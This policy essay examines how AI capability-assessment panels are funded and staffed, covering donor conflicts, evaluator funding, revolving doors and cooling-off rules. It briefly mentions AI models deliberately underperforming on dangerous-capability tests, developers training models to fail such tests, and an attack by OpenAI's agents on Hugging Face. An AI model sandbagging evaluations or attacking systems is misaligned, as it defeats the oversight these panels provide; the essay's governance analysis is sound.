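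UN bodies can publish fuller accounts of their funding. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026), a one-page statement from the secretariat of the UN climate convention, lists what each donor gave to one of the secretariat's funds by the end of August. Bloomberg Philanthropies provided $12 million of the $37 million total, and four philanthropic organisations together gave slightly more than half. With these figures, readers can judge whether the fund takes too much from one American billionaire's foundation.

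The donor of the Omidyar gift may have a financial interest in the Panel's findings. *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), an article on the conservative American news site BizPac Review, quotes a disclaimer from the *Guardian*, which also has a funding relationship with the group. According to the disclaimer, the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. The disclaimer did not give the size of the holding. It named the Omidyar Network, whereas the Panel's secretariat thanks the Omidyar Network Fund, so the donor and the shareholder may be separate legal entities. A shareholder in Anthropic would probably lose money if a finding halted the company's training, and could gain if a finding halted only a rival's.

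Ahmed (2026) makes a broader allegation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, an investigation for the British news site Byline Times. He reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties are a reason to look harder at the Panel's conclusions about those companies, but they do not show that any of them is wrong.

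### The evaluators whose results panels cite

The UN Panel does not test models, so it also depends on whoever pays for the tests it reads about. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but bases much of what it says about capabilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their examples are benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling.

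The best-known estimate of that doubling time comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a fundraising scheme run by the conference organiser TED. It has said that it does not take payment from laboratories for its evaluations, although they give it free model access and computing credits. Other evaluators sell their services, including Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

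METR's policy removes the most obvious pressure, because a laboratory cannot punish a bad result by taking its business elsewhere. But computing credits are also a form of payment. If a laboratory gives an evaluator computing that other customers would pay $200,000 for, that is a $200,000 gift, which the laboratory can decline to repeat. A foundation that supports an evaluator because it worries about AI may be less interested in paying for years of reassuring results, so an evaluator that depends on such donors could lean toward alarming results. Nobody has shown that METR's results lean either way.

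The dispute over FrontierMath shows how a laboratory's funding can go unnoticed. Epoch AI, a research institute whose data the UN Panel cites, released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 and kept most of them secret so that developers could not train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

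Few people noticed OpenAI's role until January 2025, when someone complained on the internet forum LessWrong that some of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about it. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the problems, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the institute should have been more open, but said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch said it was holding back a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

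This money does not seem to have made Epoch protect its customer. In April 2025 the institute tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10 percent, lower than the one OpenAI had reported. The gap did not prove cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power, a different version of the model and a different selection of problems.

The secrecy clause was more damaging than the payment, because an expert who cited FrontierMath in early December 2024 could not have known that a laboratory had paid for it. OpenAI's access to the problems would also have mattered if a trigger had depended on the test. A laboratory wants a high score on a mathematics test, because that helps it sell the model, and a low score on a test of dangerous skills, because a high one could stop its work. Knowing the questions in advance helps with both, since a developer can train a model to answer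 them or to fail them.

### Does payment change the answer?

None of the AI cases shows whether payment changes findings. Medicine has much better data, because thousands of studies test whether a treatment works, and researchers can compare the ones manufacturers sponsored with the rest. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence, covers 75 papers that make this comparison for drugs and medical devices.

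Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the treatment worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions favourable to the product (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would. The evidence was too limited to show whether sponsorship affected findings on side effects.

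Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers had assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they had lost track of, or whether they had left out results. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A reviewer who used only the standard quality checks would have missed whatever made the sponsored studies more favourable.

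Lundh and colleagues could not rule out that sponsored studies come out well because companies are good at choosing which drugs to test, and not because of bias. Nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random. But skill at choosing drugs is hard to reconcile with the trials Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) collected, which compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90 percent of those with a company sponsor, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. One drug beat another when its own manufacturer paid for the trial and lost when the rival's did. The drugs cannot all have been better than each other, so the companies must have gained something from how researchers designed or reported the trials, for instance by comparing their product with an unsuitable dose of the competitor's.

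Testers of AI models make a similar choice when they decide how many attempts to give a model. Suppose a model has a 0.3 percent chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt. A tester who gives it 10 attempts has a 3 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one who gives it 1,000 has a 95 percent chance. Both can run the test flawlessly and report it honestly. A laboratory that pays for only 10 attempts will usually get the result it wants, and a checklist of good practice may not reveal the problem unless it covers how the tester chose the number of attempts.

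The credit-rating industry provides more direct evidence on the effect of payment. Until the 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was confined to bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency had most to gain from a generous rating, and bonds with weaker credit, where the issuer most needed one.

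Using Moody's as a benchmark helps to rule out a general change in the economy, which would have affected both agencies. The evidence comes from a single switch by one company, but it isolates the effect of who pays better than the medical data do. The agency could work out which ratings would please its new customers without anyone having to bribe an analyst.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that a reform can fix this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They left about half the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest.

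The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so that an auditor could not win business by being lenient. They paid the auditors a fixed rate from a central pool, so a plant could not withhold the fee, and set the rate high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technical staff then remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants, which meant that auditors who invented numbers risked being caught. In the second year, the researchers also tied part of the pay to how accurate the auditors' readings were.

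Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms.

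Every plant in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the 80 percent figure. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or those measurements alone might have been enough. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real. Separating the four changes completely would have required 16 groups, one for every combination. Each would have had about 30 plants, probably too few to detect anything but very large effects.

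A capability assessment panel could copy much of this. A central fund could pay the evaluators, a draw could decide who tests which model, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Checking would be easier in one respect than in Gujarat, where a factory may burn different fuel by the time the second inspector arrives, because a laboratory can store an exact copy of a model. But the draw would achieve less, because only a few organisations can test frontier models well. If there are just three, each will soon be assigned the same laboratory again. Two teams may also get different results because one is better at getting a model to show what it can do, so docking their pay for disagreement would encourage evaluators to copy one another.

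Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment of auditors in 2015. However, it had the legal power to require plants to admit whichever auditor they were assigned. An international fund could pay for a test, but without a similar power it could not make a laboratory allow it.

### What earmarking did to the World Health Organization

If the assessed company does not pay for the assessment, the main alternatives are compulsory dues and voluntary gifts. The World Health Organization (WHO) has relied on both. In the 1970s most of its money came from dues, which each member state owes according to a formula. By the early 2020s dues provided less than a fifth. Governments and foundations gave the rest voluntarily, and most of it was earmarked for a purpose the donor named.

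Donors paid generously for some WHO programmes, such as the campaign to eradicate polio, and much less for others. For 2014 and 2015, the WHO roughly halved its budget for responding to outbreaks and crises. By March 2014, the largest Ebola epidemic on record was spreading through West Africa, and the WHO could not simply move polio money to fight it. Its response was notoriously slow, partly because of the lack of money, though reviewers also blamed the organisation's leaders for hesitating to declare an emergency.

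This is evidence that earmarking affects which subjects an organisation works on, but weaker evidence that it alters the answers. Donors could skew a panel's work through the choice of subject alone. If they paid for thematic briefs on jobs, education and child safety, and nobody paid for one on cyberattacks, every brief could be accurate and governments would still learn nothing from them about the capability most likely to justify a halt. Tucker and colleagues want pooled or ring-fenced contributions for the UN Panel instead of earmarked national donations, so that no government's support is tied to a particular output.

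Even bodies that worry about their independence find earmarked gifts hard to refuse. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), a network of social scientists, seeks many different funders so that none can interfere. Yet IPSP's *Partnership and funding* invites contributions for thematic activities and specific events. The panel's budget is between €1.5 million and €2.5 million, so a single large gift for one theme could shift much of its work.

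The WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise their dues until they cover half of its core budget, by 2030 or 2031. This should give the WHO more freedom to choose its priorities, but higher dues don't protect it if a large member leaves. In April 2020 Donald Trump suspended American payments, accusing the WHO of mishandling the Covid-19 pandemic and favouring China. In his second term he withdrew the United States, which left in January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. By then the WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

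A threat to withhold money can also follow a single scientific finding. In 2015 the WHO's cancer agency classified glyphosate, a weedkiller sold by the American company Monsanto, as probably carcinogenic to humans. In December 2017 two Republican committee leaders in the US Congress wrote to the agency's director, suggesting that American funding might end if he did not cooperate with their inquiry. The agency kept its classification. It had other member states to fund it, and the classification had no automatic consequence. The pressure would presumably have been much greater if the classification had taken glyphosate off the market worldwide.

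### Who could still cut the money off?

No funding source removes this risk completely, but it matters who can stop the funding and how quickly.

| Way of paying | What it improves | Who could still cut the money off |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | No donor chooses the topics | A large state that withholds its dues, or governments when they set the budget |
| Pooled donations | No gift pays for a particular finding | Any large donor, when its pledge runs out |
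| Ban on earmarking | The panel sets its own priorities | The same donors, who may give less if they cannot choose the purpose |
| Levy on developers | Companies pay but cannot choose the assessor | The governments that impose or collect the levy |
| Endowment | Donors lose their hold once they have paid | Nobody directly, though bad investments could shrink it |

The drawback of funding an AI panel through assessed UN dues is that more than two-fifths of its money would come from the governments of the two countries with the most important AI laboratories. The United States owes 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and China owes about 20 percent. Neither could withhold money from the panel without also withholding it from the rest of the UN, but either could press for cuts to the panel's funding in the General Assembly's budget committee, which usually decides by consensus.

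A panel that relies on voluntary contributions is less able to refuse a donor's money. The IPCC, which is funded through a voluntary trust fund, asked its member countries in July 2025 to give more. It also reduced staff travel and left a secretariat post vacant. A rule that no donor may provide more than, say, 20 percent of the budget would limit any one donor's influence, but an organisation in the IPCC's position would find it hard to turn money away.

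Pooling money also does little to limit donors' influence if they run the fund. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a proposed fund to help poorer countries develop AI skills. Donors would sit on its steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries, while independent technical panels would assess the fund's investments. That may suit a development fund, since donors want to know their money is well spent. In a fund for capability assessments, seats on the committee could let donors decide which models to test.

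The Health Effects Institute in Boston has a better arrangement for controversial findings. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each supplied about half of its core budget, while a separate scientific committee oversees the research. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The institute obtained the original data, had independent researchers reanalyse it, and in 2000 largely confirmed the results, though they were unwelcome to the carmakers who helped fund it. The carmakers' money was balanced by money from a regulator with the opposite interest, and a panel paid for only by laboratories would lack that balance.

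A compulsory levy would save a panel from having to appeal for donations every year, and international levies on companies already exist. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills, collect contributions directly from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year in a member country. But governments must first join and report which companies owe money. The United States never joined and runs its own scheme. An AI levy that excluded American laboratories would raise little money and give the panel no power over the companies that matter most.

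What is taxed would matter too. If laboratories spent $40 billion a year on training, a levy of 0.05 percent would give a panel $20 million. But if the panel then found that a threshold had been crossed and training stopped, its income would stop too, so its members and staff would have a financial reason to avoid that finding. If the levy were based on average spending over the previous three years, the panel would still receive the full $20 million in the first year of a complete halt and two-thirds of it in the second. Laboratories could also be charged according to their revenue, which would continue while they sold their existing models.

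Companies that pay a levy may also expect something in return. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which committed to deadlines for reviewing their applications. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, after the agency has negotiated terms with the industry. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than those approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding was right, the harm came from the terms attached to the fees, since the agency received the money whether or not it approved a drug. A levy for a panel would be safer if its rate were fixed for a decade and the companies had no say in how fast the panel worked.

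An endowment gives the most protection once the money has arrived. At a spending rate of 4 percent, $500 million would provide $20 million a year indefinitely. But starting one would take a very large gift, and the donors would have great influence over the founding rules. The trustees would also need to invest carefully, because a fund that tracks the American stock market holds shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, and a panel funded by its returns would lose money if it halted those companies' plans. Governments might also object to a panel that they could never discipline financially, even if its work became poor.

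Most of the leverage in these examples comes from money that donors have not yet paid. A donor who has already paid without conditions can complain about a finding but cannot take the money back. A panel that could not raise an endowment could therefore collect its budget for a full term in advance, plus a reserve for the following year. At $20 million a year, a three-year term and a one-year reserve would cost $80 million. This would give the panel time to publish an unwelcome finding, answer objections and look for new donors, unless the governments that created it closed it first.

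## What happens when experts move between laboratories and panels?

Paying a panel in advance protects its budget, but its members may still hope to work for a laboratory or may have come from one. Researchers use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people between assessed firms and the bodies that assess them. It could distort findings because members are lenient toward a future employer, are loyal to a former one, or share the outlook of laboratory staff after spending their careers in the same circles. A rule that prevents one of these problems may do nothing about the others, and researchers have measured leniency toward future employers far better than the other two.

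### Who has moved

The international panels are too new to have former members, so most of the documented moves involve national institutes. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and left in February 2025. During her year there, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*). Nothing suggests she favoured Anthropic while in office.

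In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the same body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. He was gone within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from unnamed sources, in which the department settled on someone else while Burns was still onboarding. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

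If the *Post* is right, the US government enforced an unwritten rule about former employers and applied it to a man from a laboratory with which it was in open dispute. A published rule covering recent staff of every laboratory would have made it harder to single out one company's people.

The UK AI Security Institute routinely recruits from laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind to join the institute in December 2023 and officially started the following April. He is now leaving to found a non-profit research organisation, so experts who come from laboratories do not always return to them.

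Laboratories also hire people who shape AI policy but don't test models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became Anthropic's global affairs chief in August 2026. He had co-led a 2025 study that helped inform AI legislation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British government on AI, joined the company the next month. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic*, a hostile opinion piece, objects mainly to the access he will have to senior politicians and officials. That access could matter when governments define capability triggers, but neither man was in a position to bias a test result.

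### Members who are still employed by a company

Oweke counts four members of the UN Panel whose primary post is at a large American technology company. He does not name them, but his count matches the number of members on the United Nations list from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The count leaves out members with commercial posts elsewhere, such as Román Orús, co-founder and chief science officer of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing.

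These four already have an employer that a finding could harm and that could make their working lives difficult. Oweke notes that some of the companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. He also says governments widely agreed on the need to protect the Panel from big technology companies. Even so, the resolution does not bar company employees.

There is no evidence that any of the four has softened the Panel's work. With 10 percent of the seats, they could not block or pass a majority decision by themselves. They could have more influence in discussion, since a colleague who has never trained a large model may find it hard to argue with someone who does it professionally.

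### Leniency toward a future employer

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that some examiners later joined. Examiners had a financial reason to move, since they earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years at the office, while a new patent attorney at a law firm could make as much as $160,000.

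The patent office assigns applications within each narrow technical field more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, allowing for differences in the quality of the firms' applications. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions.

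Two further results suggest that examiners had future jobs in mind when deciding cases, and did not simply favour firms they admired and later joined. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and weaker in recessions. It also extended to other firms in the same postcode as the eventual employer, which received 6.2 to 11 percent more patents even though they never hired the examiner, presumably because the examiner wanted to work in that neighbourhood and did not yet know which firm would have an opening.

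The postcode result suggests that tracking where panel members later work is not enough to police a panel. An investigator who checked only the members who joined laboratories, and only the findings about those laboratories, would miss any favours done for other companies that might have made an offer. The investigator also might not find an explicit agreement. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that tacit understandings, or even social norms, would produce the same pattern in the data.

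Credit-rating analysts show a smaller effect. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared departing analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other firms they covered. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the difference was roughly 10 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

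Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that the hope of a better job can also improve an analyst's work. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of complex securities between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later revised ratings that had turned out wrong, and Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy by the size of those revisions. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78 percent more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank.

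That could simply mean that banks hire talented people. But Kempf also compared the same analysts when the banks had more openings and when they had fewer, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44 percent. The analysts seem to have worked harder when they had a better chance of getting a good job.

The same analysts also did favours for banks that might hire them. General optimism did not help them get hired, but optimism about a particular bank's deals raised their chance of a job there. ProMarket reports that Kempf considers it rare for analysts to rate their future employer before they move. In her own sample, though, 13 percent of the analysts, or about 32 people, joined a prestigious bank whose deals they had personally rated.

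### When the prospect of a job goes with toughness

The evidence on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, looks more reassuring. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later left for private law firms. If lawyers got these jobs by being lenient, those who left should have been easier on the companies they prosecuted.

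The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyers also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally. In cases involving damages, lawyers who later left the SEC had won more money than those who stayed, and they were no softer on the other two measures. The toughest were those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of the range for such work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28 percent higher damages, and their cases were 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

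On a few measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff. Those firms may have been paying for contacts more than skill.

The data also cover only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so they would miss a lawyer who helped a future employer's client by letting an investigation lapse. deHaan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The equivalent on an AI panel would be a member who persuades colleagues that a certain capability is not worth testing for, which would leave no finding to compare with the truth.

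### Which of these jobs is most like a panel member's?

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door is desirable can depend on the agency. The studies above suggest why. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants people who know how to build a strong case, and a record of big cases shows that they do. The firm also benefits when the SEC enforces aggressively, because worried companies need lawyers, whereas a patent firm gains nothing from a tough examiner.

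The institutions also differ in how likely a bad decision is to have consequences for the person who made it, and leniency was largest where this was least likely. An SEC lawyer faces opposing counsel and sometimes a judge, and a separate team at Moody's revisits each rating. At the patent office, busy supervisors approve most of what junior examiners decide, and few patents are tested in court.

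A laboratory has some reason to hire tough assessors, since it needs people who can find dangerous behaviour before its customers do. A panel member who spotted a capability that a company's own testers had missed would look very employable. But unlike a defence firm, the laboratory hiring the assessor would also bear the consequences of the assessor's findings. In that respect, panel members are closest to the credit analysts Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied, who went to work for the companies they had rated.

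Panel members also have far fewer possible employers. An analyst who annoys one bank can apply to another, but a worldwide halt would hurt every frontier laboratory, so a member who voted for it might struggle to find a job at any of them. Members would most likely work carefully on ordinary questions and show some leniency on the few findings that would be very expensive for the industry. This is an inference, because no study has followed AI assessors into their next jobs.

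Professors with tenure have less to gain from a laboratory's goodwill than younger researchers on short contracts. A panel's technical staff may be the most exposed to this influence, because they run the tests or summarise the results and are the people laboratories most want to hire. A rule that covers only panel members would not apply to them.

### Former employers

There is little evidence for the common assumption that former laboratory staff will protect their old company. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not.

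That comparison tests whether former defence lawyers are softer in general. It does not show how they treated their old firm's clients, which would be closer to the case of a former Anthropic employee assessing an Anthropic model. She might be lenient because she is fond of the company or still has many friends there. She might also be harder on it than other panellists, because she knows its weak points or left after a quarrel. If she still owns shares, she has a financial interest, and a panel can deal with that separately from loyalty.

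### The complaint about effective altruism

Panel members can share laboratories' assumptions without having worked for one. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and look for the risk of capture at the top of the agency instead. An article in ProMarket examines where lawyers in the SEC's enforcement division worked before and after their time there. None of those identified as working there in 2015 left for traditional work representing shareholders who sue companies. None of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had come from that side of the profession, and only five of the lawyers identified in 2019 had any experience of it.

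A lawyer who has worked only for the government or for corporate defendants may find the defendants' arguments more reasonable than a shareholders' lawyer would. The counts show whose experience the agency lacks, but not whether this led it to decide any case wrongly.

Critics make a similar complaint about AI evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of its supporters consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to both the movement and the companies they would police.

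The ties she lists are personal. A lead outside investigator of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano previously worked at OpenAI and at the US AI Safety Institute. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit and people from the laboratories are well suited to evaluating models.

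METR's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that OpenAI's money or Christiano's seat influenced the investigation, but it does not settle whether people who share friends, donors and worries also share blind spots. The remark about a small community explains how the ties formed, though anyone in a close-knit profession could say the same.

The critics have a problem too, because their two objections predict opposite errors. Evaluators steeped in effective altruism would be expected to exaggerate danger, and evaluators who are too friendly with the companies to play it down. Whether METR published an alarming or a reassuring result, one group of critics could attribute it to bias. A better test would be to give the same model to METR and to a team from outside the circle. That team could come from the defence contractor Booz Allen, which Curi mentions evaluates AI systems for its clients.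 The complaint would be much weaker if the two teams agreed, and if they disagreed, a panel could examine whether the cause was outlook or skill.

### Cooling-off periods before joining

Some of these ties would weaken if experts had to wait between jobs. A cooling-off period can apply before someone joins a panel or after they leave it. A wait before joining is meant to reduce loyalty to a former employer, where the evidence of harm is weakest, and the panel has to do without the expert in the meantime. Irving officially started at the British institute about four months after he left DeepMind, so a one-year rule would have kept him out until the end of 2024.

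Knowledge of frontier models also goes out of date quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within a year. He adds that developers adjust their models almost weekly. He also notes that several legal thresholds for frontier AI failed to cover the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in steps, because the drafters had not foreseen them. An expert who sat out for two years would miss two of these tenfold drops in cost and perhaps a change in how laboratories build their models.

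Some expertise lasts longer. A person who knows how to design a fair experiment, or how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming, will still be useful after two years away. The waiting time could therefore depend on the role, since the people who run tests need recent experience more than those who judge whether the results show that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Cooling-off periods after leaving

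A waiting period after experts leave a panel addresses the better-documented risk, but the usual rules are too weak. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former enforcement director, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent its clients before the agency for a year, but he could still advise his colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* cites a count of 789 notices in five years in which former SEC staff said they would represent companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving.

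Rules of this kind stop people from exploiting their old contacts, but a panel has to guard against what members might do while still serving in the hope of a job afterwards. To prevent that, the rule would have to bar members from taking the job for a time after they leave.

Even then, a member can still gain from a job that starts after the ban ends. Suppose a laboratory would pay her $400,000 a year more than her university does, and she expects to stay for five years. The job is worth an extra $2 million to her. She loses almost nothing by waiting if the laboratory will hold the job open for a year, but she loses the whole $2 million if it won't. Laboratories change their plans so often that few could credibly promise a post 12 months ahead, which may make a one-year ban more effective in AI than in law or banking.

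A cooling-off period would also put people off serving, since a researcher might well decline an unpaid seat if it meant giving up the best jobs in her field for a year. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for cooling-off periods, because a ban could deter talented people and remove a reason to work hard. Kempf prefers a narrow ban, covering only the firms an analyst has recently rated, because a broad one would reduce effort more.

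A narrow ban is hard to write for a panel that assesses only five or six laboratories. If every member votes on all of them, the narrow ban becomes a broad one. The panel could assign each member to two laboratories and leave her free to join the others, but the patent study suggests that people are also lenient toward employers they might join. If one laboratory's model could trigger a halt for everyone, its rivals would also care about the vote of a member assigned to it.

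Paying departing members to wait before joining a frontier laboratory seems more promising. If five members left each year and each received $300,000 to wait 12 months, the cost would be $1.5 million, or 7.5 percent of a $20 million budget. The panel could pay in monthly instalments and stop if the person took a forbidden job. A laboratory might compensate its new recruit for the lost payments, so governments would also need laboratories to promise not to hire former members during those 12 months. There are so few of these companies that it would at least be easy to notice which one had broken its promise.

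### Limiting the share of members from industry

A panel could also admit a limited number of members with recent laboratory experience. For example, it might allow at most 3 of its 15 members to have worked for a frontier developer in the past two years. If a finding needs eight votes, those three can neither pass nor block it on their own. This limit keeps current knowledge on the panel that a strict cooling-off rule would exclude.

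The cap limits votes more effectively than influence. When the other 12 members do not understand how a laboratory trained a model, they may accept whatever the three tell them. Choosing the three from different companies would help, because someone who had worked at OpenAI could then challenge a claim by someone from Anthropic. The three might still share assumptions common to the whole industry.

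Who counts toward the cap also depends on how it is defined. The UN Panel's member from Salesforce might not count, because his company sells AI products but is not usually considered a frontier developer. A professor who has never been on a laboratory's payroll would not count either, even if she hoped to join one next year. The cap is based on past and current employment, but the best evidence of bias concerns future jobs.

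The small pool of specialists creates another problem. If 40 of 60 qualified candidates have recent laboratory experience, and a 15-seat panel can include only three of them, the other 12 seats must go to more than half of the remaining 20 people. The standard of members would probably fall, and a government or donor with influence over a few university departments could affect a large share of the panel.

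### How long should members serve?

Rotation, the planned replacement of members after a fixed term, limits how long a member's ties can influence a panel. The UN Panel's members serve for three years. The EU panel's members serve for 24 months, and the European Commission can renew their terms. The Commission appointed the EU experts in June 2026. About a fifth of the way through their first term, on 23 November, they met in person for the first time and were still discussing the scope of their initial work on subjects such as evaluations and cyber risk, according to the Commission.

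Financial auditing offers the most evidence on compulsory rotation. An auditor who has checked the same company for many years may become too trusting, or too keen to keep the contract. Since 2016 the EU has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, with some extensions allowed. Italy has had such a rule since 1975. Companies there hired auditors for three years and could renew twice, so an audit firm had to leave after nine years.

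Mara Cameran and colleagues used the Italian system to separate the effect of familiarity with a client from the effect of hoping to be reappointed. Their 2016 study found that auditors became stricter about how companies reported their profits in the final three-year period, when reappointment was no longer possible. The auditors knew their clients best at that point, so familiarity had not made them lenient. A 2015 study by Cameran and other colleagues found that new auditors worked longer hours, and that the quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than later on.

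In China, where individual audit partners have to rotate, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that auditors demanded more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The new partner looks at the accounts afresh, and the old one presumably does not want to leave mistakes for a colleague to find. But after South Korea made companies change audit firms every six years, Soo Young Kwon and colleagues (2014) found higher fees and no clear gain in audit quality.

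Laboratories do not choose or reappoint panel members the way companies choose auditors, so the Italian results are most relevant to the bodies that control renewal, such as the Commission in the EU. The results support a single, non-renewable term. They also suggest that three years may be too short, since a panel that replaced its members every three years would always be in the period when Italian auditors did their worst work. Panel members may learn faster than auditors, though, because they are studying a field they already know rather than an unfamiliar company's books.

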